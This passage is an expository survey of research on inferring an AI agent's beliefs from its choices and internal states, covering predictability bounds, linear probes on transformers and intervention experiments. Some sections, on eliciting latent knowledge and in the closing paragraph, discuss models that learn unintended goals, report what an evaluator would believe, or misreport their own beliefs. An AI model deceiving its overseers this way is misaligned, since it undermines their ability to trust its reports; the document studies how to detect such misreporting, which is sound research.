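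Bellot and colleagues define an agent's preference gap as the difference between what it expects from two decisions. The gap in favour of B could be as low as $0.4-0.8=-0.4$, and the gap in favour of A could be as low as $0.2-1=-0.8$. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the lowest possible gap in favour of the other is positive. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

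Bellot and colleagues consider every model that fits the data without favoring any of them, so their numbers do not mean that the agent will probably choose B. They acknowledge that treating the models this way may be a limitation. An observer could give simpler models more weight, but would then have to justify a measure of simplicity.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when the agent is choosing between only two treatments.

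The main theorem says when this is possible, for an intervention that sets some variables to the values $z$. Suppose the agent sees some context $c$, such as the patient's age, before it decides. Measure utility $Y$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and write $E_d$ for its average after decision $d$ in the observed data. Let $p_d$ be the probability of $z$ after decision $d$, $q_d$ the probability of $c$ and $z$ together, and $m_d$ the average utility when both hold. The lowest and highest values that a grounded agent could expect from $d$ are

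$$L_d=\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+1-p_d},\qquad U_d=\frac{m_d\,q_d+1-p_d}{q_d+1-p_d}.$$

The observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ has $L_d>U_{d^*}$, meaning that the worst the agent could expect from $d$ is better than the best it could expect from $d^*$. The proof of the "only if" part builds a model that fits the data and reaches both extremes at once, much as the second model in the table does.

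If there is no context, both denominators equal 1 and the two limits differ by $1-p_d$, the share of observed cases in which the new condition did not hold. Prediction therefore improves when the condition was already common, because the intervention changes nothing for people who already met it. Suppose 80% of the original patients had high blood pressure, and A worked for half of them and B for all of them, as in the example. The agent would then expect A to work for between 40% and 60% of patients and B for between 80% and 100%, so it would certainly choose B.

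If the decisions do not affect $z$, the condition without context simplifies to

$$E_d[Y\mid z]-E_{d^*}[Y\mid z]>\frac{1-P(z)}{P(z)}.$$

The left side cannot exceed 1, so if the new condition held in half of the observed cases or fewer, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data they have. In the medical example, the difference among patients with high blood pressure is 0.5, so more than two thirds of the patients would need to have high blood pressure for the observer to rule out a decision. If the condition never occurred, the data place no limits on what the agent expects.

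### Other changes and weaker assumptions

Observing the agent in more than one environment helps, provided it is grounded in each. Suppose the new condition is having high blood pressure and following a low-salt diet, and each independently applies to half of the patients. A quarter of the patients meet both, so the limits for each treatment are 0.75 apart. In a clinic where everyone follows the diet and half have high blood pressure, the limits would be only 0.5 apart.

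Sometimes the observer knows that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what. Patients with high blood pressure in a new hospital may then be quite different from those in the old one. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out nothing in this case. Knowing how common the visible characteristics have become helps a little, as in their example of an older population in which 90% of patients have high blood pressure.

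The next table compares several versions of the example. A value of −1 means that the data say nothing.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is grounded, and the drug keeps blood pressure high | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but the agent may misplace a tenth of patients | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| The same as the first row, but the agent has its own measure of recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
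| Blood pressure is high in 90% of new patients, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed | −1 | −1 |

The second row relaxes grounding. For each treatment, the agent may put up to 10% of patients in the wrong category of blood pressure and recovery. Bellot and colleagues estimated these gaps as −0.55 and −0.88 by trying random errors, but the worst possible errors give the slightly lower figures in the table.

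In the third row, the agent pursues its own measure of recovery, which agrees with the official one for at least 90% of officially recovered patients. If the two measures need not be related, both gaps fall to −1. The observer can also allow for an agent that overlooks small differences between decisions. The observer then rules out a decision only if another is better by more than the agent might overlook.

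Assumptions about causes can make prediction much easier. If the agent believes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, it expects patients on the drug to respond like those whose blood pressure was already high. B worked for all of those patients and A for half, so the agent will choose B. Bellot and colleagues study a milder assumption, that a recorded variable accounts for any such factor, and show that it also narrows the limits. The agent has to share the assumption, because the observer is predicting the agent's choice, not the patients' recovery.

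### Does the agent think its decisions are fair or harmful?

Some beliefs are about what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances. Under one definition, a decision is fair to someone if it would have turned out equally well for them had they belonged to a different group, such as another race or sex. Suppose an agent knows that its loans turn out well for 70% of borrowers from one group. How often does it think the loans would have turned out well if these same borrowers had belonged to the other group?

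The agent's answer could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the gap between the two figures could be anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. Nobody sees the same borrower in both groups, so grounding does not restrict this belief. An observer can never show that the agent thinks it is being unfair, because a gap of zero always fits the data. They also cannot show that it thinks it is close to fair, because the possible range is always 100 points wide.

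This result is about the agent's beliefs, not its conduct. If the agent refuses every applicant from one group, anyone with the records can see that.

Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, which compares outcomes when an intervention sets both the person's group and all their other visible characteristics. The agent's behaviour narrows the possible range of the gap in outcomes, but their formulas imply that this range always includes zero, so an observer cannot prove that the agent thinks it is discriminating.

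Harm is less elusive. On the definition they use, a treatment harms a patient who would have recovered on the alternative but does not recover on this one. In the medical example without the second drug, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Perhaps B works for everyone whom A would have helped, and harms nobody. Or perhaps the two treatments help entirely different people, and B harms 40%. In general, the share harmed by $d$ compared with $d_0$ lies between

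$$\max\{0,\;E_{d_0}[Y]-E_d[Y]\}\quad\text{and}\quad\min\{E_{d_0}[Y],\;1-E_d[Y]\}.$$

(The paper prints a different formula, which appears to be a slip because it gives a harm of 1 for two treatments that always work, when neither could harm anyone.) Looking at patients with high and low blood pressure separately reduces the upper limit in the example from 40% to 20%. An observer can therefore sometimes show that the agent expects to do little harm. But an agent that maximises recovery picks the treatment with the higher recovery rate. The lower limit for that treatment is always zero, so the agent's choice can never prove that it expects to harm anyone.

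### What grounding assumes

Grounding, which Bellot and colleagues also call competence, is a demanding assumption. The agent must be right about every available decision, including those it avoids. The observer also needs data on all of them, so the agent must have tried each one at least occasionally. This is reasonable for a program that has explored its environment during training.

Without grounding, an observer who sees the agent choose B learns that it prefers B now, but not what it expects from either treatment under any conditions. Even with grounding, an agent can have something like a dogmatic prior about new conditions. For example, it could believe, as in the second model, that B fails for every patient whose blood pressure the drug has raised, and still have been right about every patient it had treated.

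The theorems about competent agents offer some support for grounding, but an agent's competence may be uneven. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that carries out tasks on websites may depend on a few crucial steps, such as logging in and submitting a form, and can succeed with a completely wrong model of things that don't matter to its tasks. Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore check the agent's model one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. They show that any model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must differ appreciably from the real world outside the transitions that pass. An observer could assume grounding for the transitions that pass and not for the others, but one of the others may become important if conditions change.

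Predicting what an agent will do also requires knowing its goal. Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Richens and Everitt, note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that the earlier work allows for an unintended goal only if it correlates with the measured one. Two goals can lead to the same decisions throughout training and very different ones afterwards. For example, a program trained to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct, may learn to report either whether the code works or whether the engineer would think it works. The two goals lead to different reports only for code with faults that the engineer would miss.

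Asking an agent what it believes may not reveal its beliefs. Friedl and colleagues prove that training on the agent's answers alone cannot guarantee honest ones, even if every judgement made during training is correct. If the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation, and the training method does not favour one fully capable agent over another, training may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe instead of its own beliefs. The theorem does not show how likely this is.

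### Evidence from language models

The bounds describe what an observer can guarantee, but real agents may be more predictable. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number representing a degree of belief could predict a language model's decisions. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they asked three questions about probability and 13 that called for a decision.

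Researchers inferred each model's belief about a new case from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. For the best models, a single stated probability improved on guessing by over 90% as much as all the other answers combined.

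Smolin and Wilder also tested new framings and new subject areas. Someone who maximises expected utility should treat three of their framings alike: acting when the probability exceeds one third, counting a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and accepting a bet that pays two to one. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the question was framed as a bet, but the strongest models showed little of this tendency. Predictions for the strongest models also remained accurate when the link between belief and decision was estimated from two subject areas and tested on the third.

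This is good evidence that an inferred belief can predict answers to new questions about the same case. It does not fill the gap that Bellot and colleagues identified, because Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief afresh for each case, from the model's other answers about that case. Only the model's way of turning beliefs into decisions carried over to the new subject. To predict its choice of treatment for patients on the second drug, an observer would need to know, before asking it anything about those patients, what it would believe about them. The experiments also covered only single decisions about yes-or-no facts.

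*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) proposes a way to check whether a model's stated probability is the belief that guides its choices. For example, a model may give many patients the same 30% chance of disease but choose to test only some of them. If the tested patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model's choices must draw on information that the stated probability leaves out. When Smolin and Wilder applied this check to the beliefs they had inferred, they found that capable models' choices drew on little information that those beliefs left out.

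Beliefs can also differ between runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Predictions of the model's decision were usually better when the observer inferred the belief from answers that followed the same reasoning as the decision.

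## Can beliefs be read from an agent's internal states?

Behaviour does not fully reveal an agent's beliefs, and the agent's own account of them may be dishonest. If the agent is a computer program, the observer can also stop it and inspect its memory. An agent that does well at enough tasks must distinguish certain histories in its memory, so the memory should contain some evidence of its beliefs. But the memory is a collection of numbers, and the observer needs a way to translate them into beliefs.

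### What a reading would have to be

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define such a translation. Take a machine with an internal state $m$. It performs an action $\omega(m)$, receives an input $i$ and moves to a new internal state $m'$. The observer supplies a POMDP, with hidden states and rewards, and an interpretation map $\psi$, which assigns to every internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states. Write $\kappa(h',i\mid h,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in hidden state $h$ leads to hidden state $h'$ and input $i$. The reading is consistent if, for every move the machine can make,

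$$\psi(h'\mid m')=\frac{\sum_h \kappa(h',i\mid h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h\mid m)}{\sum_{h,h''}\kappa(h'',i\mid h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h\mid m)}$$

and if $\omega(m)$ is an optimal action for an agent with the belief $\psi(m)$. The equation is Bayes' rule. It sets no requirement when the POMDP gives an input zero probability, because Bayes' rule then has no answer.

Neither condition depends on the real world, so a machine can meet both while its beliefs are entirely wrong. Biehl and Virgo check the definition on a problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. Their machine's internal state is the probability of one of two hidden states, and the best action changes when that probability reaches 0.1188. The definition also covers machines whose internal states encode probabilities indirectly, for example as a tally.

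In the two-door problem, suppose a machine keeps a tally, adding 1 for each signal that favours the left door and subtracting 1 for each signal that favours the right. After every signal it chooses a door or walks away, without seeing the result. The hazard does not move. The table gives three maps for this machine. The hazard-seeking agent wants to find the hazard and thinks each signal has a 0.15 probability of being correct.

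| Tally | Action | Trusting agent's belief that the left door is safe | Doubtful agent's | Hazard-seeking agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | walk away | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | walk away | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 2 | open left | 0.970 | 0.845 | 0.030 |
| 3 | open left | 0.995 | 0.927 | 0.005 |

All three maps are consistent. Each signal moves the tally by one step, and on each map one step multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, as Bayes' rule requires. The observer can see everything in the machine's memory and still can't say how reliable it thinks the signals are, or whether it wants to find the hazard. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a fourth map for such a tally, with an accuracy of 0.75, on which a tally of 2 means a belief of 0.9. (Their printed formula has a slip, since its two probabilities add up to only a half.)

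The maps can also differ in what they take the hidden states to be. Another machine counts the two kinds of signal separately. Under one map, it is estimating the bias of a coin, which could be anything from 0 to 1. A second map uses only the difference between the counts, and under it the machine is deciding between two coins, one that lands "left" 75% of the time and one that lands "right" 75% of the time. After 80 lefts and 74 rights, the machine expects about 52% lefts under the first map. Under the second, it is 99.9% sure that the coin lands "left" 75% of the time, even though that coin would hardly ever produce such a record, because Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses that the map includes.

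Whether an agent's internal states can be read as beliefs also depends on how we assume the world changes. Suppose a machine remembers only the last signal. If the hazard stays put, a second "left" in a row should strengthen the machine's belief, but its internal state doesn't change. The only consistent maps from states to beliefs are then degenerate, such as one on which the signals carry no information. But if the hazard is moved at random before every signal, the last signal is all the machine needs to remember.

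The definition excludes some readings. For example, Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine with finitely many states can jump from any state to any other, whatever the input, a consistent map must assign the same belief to every state.

An observer can still find some map from internal states to beliefs for almost any system that works. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, consider agents that keep something within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with room temperature. For simplicity, they treat a belief as a set of states the world might be in, without probabilities. Suppose $R$ is a set of acceptable pairs of agent state and world state, and the agent and the world never leave $R$ once they are in it. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer can attribute to it the belief that the world is in one of the states paired with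 $x$ in $R$. The next world state is then always among those paired with the agent's next state, so the attributed beliefs stay true as they change. Every successful regulator therefore has beliefs in this sense.

They point out that even a doorstop has a map from internal states to beliefs. It has one internal state, and so one belief, which never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. We therefore learn more from how much the attributed beliefs vary with the agent's observations than from whether a map exists.

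Like the doorstop, the agent that always pulls the first lever needs only one internal state. An observer can map that state to the dogmatic prior's 91% probability of ruin. This probability never changes while the agent keeps pulling the first lever, so the map meets both of Biehl and Virgo's conditions. A map on which the agent simply prefers the first lever also meets them. Inspecting such an agent's memory therefore does not rule out a contrived prior.

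### Belief states in trained networks

Training may produce probabilities in a neural network's memory even though nobody writes them there. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The sequences came from hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions or rewards. In these models, a hidden state changes at random and produces a symbol at each step. Because the researchers knew the models, they could calculate the belief about the hidden state that Bayes' rule gives after any sequence.

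One example shows why a good predictor needs more than its next prediction. A process repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who knows this pattern has to work out where in the cycle the process is.

| Symbols seen | What comes next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | any of the three, with equal chances | 1/2 | 1/2 |
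| 1, 0 | the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal chances | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | the random symbol | 1/2 | 1 |

The three beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, but a network that failed to distinguish them would make worse predictions one step later.

Shai and colleagues looked for the beliefs in the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the sequence that every layer of the network reads and adds to. They used linear regression to find weights $W$ and constants $c$ such that

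$$b\approx Wa+c,$$

where $a$ is the list of numbers and $b$ is the correct belief. Researchers call a fitted map of this kind a linear probe. In the main experiment, the process had three hidden states, so each belief was a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form an intricate fractal, and the probe recovered a close likeness of it from 64 numbers.

They checked that fitting the probe had not created the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and refitted the probe, its predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A probe fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

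A second process produced two random bits and then a third bit that depended on whether they matched. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true beliefs, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-symbol predictions. The network had therefore kept distinctions it did not need for predicting the next symbol. The probe recovered them only when applied to all the layers at once.

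These worlds were tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues also say they tested only whether the results of Bayesian updating are present in the networks, not whether the networks carry out the updating.

### Larger worlds and more natural text

A general belief about a realistic world would need far more numbers than a network can store. If a world has five independent parts with three states each, a general belief about the whole takes 242 numbers, but separate beliefs about the parts take ten. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows that storing the beliefs separately loses no information, provided the parts are independent given what the network has seen. The trained transformers came close to doing this, with the belief about each part stored in its own set of directions, nearly perpendicular to the others. Separate storage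 would lose information in a two-door problem where the agent is also unsure how reliable the signals are. After two signals favouring the left door, the chance that it is safe depends on the signals' reliability, and separate beliefs about safety and reliability cannot represent that dependence.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran a similar experiment on text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its internal numbers in one of eight unrelated directions, which slightly changed its choice of words. The active direction was the hidden state. The eight states formed a ring, and at each word or part of a word, the hidden state had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new, smaller network on the text and looked for beliefs about the hidden state.

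The best probe had an $R^2$ of 0.49. Its top guess was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. But a control network reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents, even though it had no ring to learn because the state in its training text could jump to any of the other seven. Jerpelea attributes the 0.08 difference to knowledge of which states are neighbours. In support of this, the two networks did equally well on the part of each document before the first move, where that knowledge is useless.

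The control network probably had beliefs too, but ones suited to a world where any state can follow any other. A probe fitted to the ring world's beliefs recovered them from the control network almost as easily as from the ring-world network. A fairly good probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network holds the beliefs the probe was fitted to find.

Jerpelea also describes a partly misleading pattern. The average internal numbers for the eight states formed a ring in the right order, but some of this came from leftover traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour. Without those traces, the ring was no longer the most prominent pattern. The true order still accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders did. The effect is modest, since the average across all 2,520 orders is 29%, but neither control network favoured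 the true order.

Nobody knows in advance which hidden states an existing language model may have beliefs about. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four states would, and found 13 promising groups. These shapes could arise by accident if each feature covered one corner and nothing represented a mixture. Levinson therefore tested whether the position within the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, compared with none of three randomly assembled groups.

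The group with the best further evidence seems to concern grammatical person, as in "I", "you" and "they". When Levinson pushed the model towards one corner, the text changed to match in 42% of cases, the highest score of any group, but one of the random groups scored 36%. The group passed the prediction test near the corners, where a belief would be almost certain, but not in the middle, where it would be divided. Levinson calls the results preliminary, and they provide little evidence so far about whether the model represents degrees of belief.

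A task with numbers gives clearer results. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had roughly the right average and spread. As the distribution's average varied, the model's internal state moved along a smooth curve. When the average jumped from 300 to 700 within a list, the average of the predictions followed quickly. The spread of the predictions widened at first, as it would if the model were uncertain about the distribution, and took about 300 more numbers to settle.

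### What a successful probe leaves open

Suppose an agent in the two-door problem stores its last five signals, as $+1$ for left and $-1$ for right, but always opens the door that the latest signal favours. The log-odds that the left door is safe are

$$(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5)\,\log\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is a linear function of the stored numbers. A linear probe can recover the correct belief exactly, although the agent never adds up its signals. After four signals for the left door and one for the right, the probe gives a 99.5% chance that the left door is safe, and the agent opens the right one. The information is present but mostly unused, and the probe does the addition. The shuffling test would not reveal the problem, because the stored signals really do determine the belief.

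A failed probe is not conclusive either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer built by hand to predict the matching-bits process perfectly, but a linear probe does not find the beliefs in it.

The observer also chooses the names of the hidden states. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same symbols. They expect a network to represent the smallest of these, since it receives only the symbols. In the two-door problem, "the left door is safe and signals are 85% reliable" predicts the same signals as "the right door is safe and signals are 15% reliable". Training a network only to predict signals favors neither description, so its internal states cannot show which one it believes.

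Finally, a probe finds a belief by comparing internal states in which that belief differs, so it cannot detect one that is the same in every state, such as the lever agent's fear of ruin.

### Criteria for a belief

In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four criteria for deciding whether something inside a language model represents its beliefs:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
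- Coherence: it obeys the rules of probability, at least roughly.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its behaviour.

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to test, but it can mislead. Researchers who fit a probe to the truth, or to the beliefs of an ideal observer, treat any false belief as noise, even though false beliefs are often what they most want to find. They can avoid this problem by fitting the probe where the agent is well informed and applying it elsewhere, but only if the reading is uniform across both settings.

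An experimenter can also build coherence into a probe without noticing. If the probabilities in each belief in the data add up to 1, the outputs of an ordinary linear regression with a constant term will add up to 1 for any input. A better test compares readings from separate questions. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein gives the example that the probability of "yes" to "is A true?" should equal the probability of "no" to "is A not true?".

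In the number experiment, Sarfati and colleagues fitted a probe to tell an average of 300 from one of 350. The probe became less useful the further the averages were from that range, and no single direction in the model represented "higher average". But the probes for different averages changed smoothly from one to the next, and the researchers could construct working probes for averages in between. Uniformity may therefore require a curved map, which a test with one straight probe would miss.

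### Changing the belief and watching the behaviour

To test whether an agent uses the information in its internal numbers, an experimenter changes those numbers and sees whether the behaviour changes as the new belief would require. If someone raises the tally in the two-door machine from 1 to 2, the machine opens the left door instead of walking away, as it would after another signal. This shows that the machine's choices depend on the tally, which a probe alone could not show.

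However, the result is the same on all three maps in the table, because the trusting, doubtful and hazard-seeking agents would all open the left door. Interventions can show which internal quantity affects an agent's choice, but not what that quantity means.

Experiments that change an agent's memory can also give a false positive. One example is the agent that stores five signals and chooses a door using only the latest. Pushing its memory in the direction the probe uses changes all five stored numbers, including the latest, so the agent switches doors and appears to use the total. A better experiment changes the first four signals from left to right and leaves the fifth alone. The probe's reading for the left door falls from 99.5% to less than 0.1%, but the agent opens the right door both before and after the change.

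Sarfati and colleagues met a similar problem in practice when they tried to change Llama's belief about the average from 300 to 500. The standard method is to add half the difference between the typical internal numbers for 300 and those for 700. This centred the predictions on 500 but made their spread much too wide, because the midpoint of the straight line between the two lies off the curve. When the researchers followed the curve instead, the average changed and the spread stayed close to its correct value. Someone using the standard method to study how a model acts when it expects 500 would therefore have been studying a model that was also much less certain.

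Interventions are more informative if an agent uses the same internal quantity for several purposes. The trusting agent and the confident agent start with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.8 that the left door is safe, but they always make the same choices. Looking inside may not distinguish them, because an observer can relabel a stored 0.8 as 0.5 and adjust the payoffs to match. But suppose the program also uses the stored number to predict the next signal. If signals are 85% reliable, the chance that the next signal favours the left door is 0.71 with a belief of 0.8, and 0.5 with a belief of 0.5. If changing the stored number alters both the predictions and the choices in the right proportions, the relabelled version no longer fits, at least if the observer takes the signals' reliability as given.

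### What a language model says, stores and acts on

Goldstein doubts that the probabilities inside a language model could be beliefs, even if they were perfectly coherent. Beliefs are supposed to combine with desires to produce action, but a language model calculates how likely each next word is and selects one of the likely ones. Goldstein argues that selecting the most likely description of an action is different from selecting the action with the highest expected value.

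In one of his examples, A and B can't both be true, and a model's probabilities are coherent. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 when asked about B, and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". If it always gives the likelier answer, it denies A, denies B and affirms "A or B", which is contradictory. But an agent with the same probabilities would also give these answers if it wanted to get as many right as possible, since each is more likely right than wrong. The example therefore doesn't show that the model lacks beliefs.

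Goldstein makes the stronger claim that such a system will also have cyclic preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, so that a trader could take its money. The claim applies mainly when each question comes in a separate conversation. Within one conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of its input, and Goldstein allows that the model might act as a single agent.

The contrast between likelihood and value also weakens once developers train a model with rewards. If training makes the model assign the highest probability to actions that have earned high rewards, choosing the most likely action can amount to choosing the most valuable one. Experiments can test whether a particular model's choices respond to both probabilities and payoffs. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the strongest models' choices do, and that these models largely act on their stated probabilities.

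A probe gives a third probability, alongside the one a model states and the one its choices imply, and can help explain why those two disagree. Suppose a model says that the left door is 70% likely to be safe, but a probe reads 97%. If the model bets as though the chance were 97%, and its bets shift accordingly when an experimenter changes the internal quantity the probe reads, the model is probably misreporting what it believes. If it bets as though the chance were 70%, the probe has more likely found evidence that the model stored but did not use.
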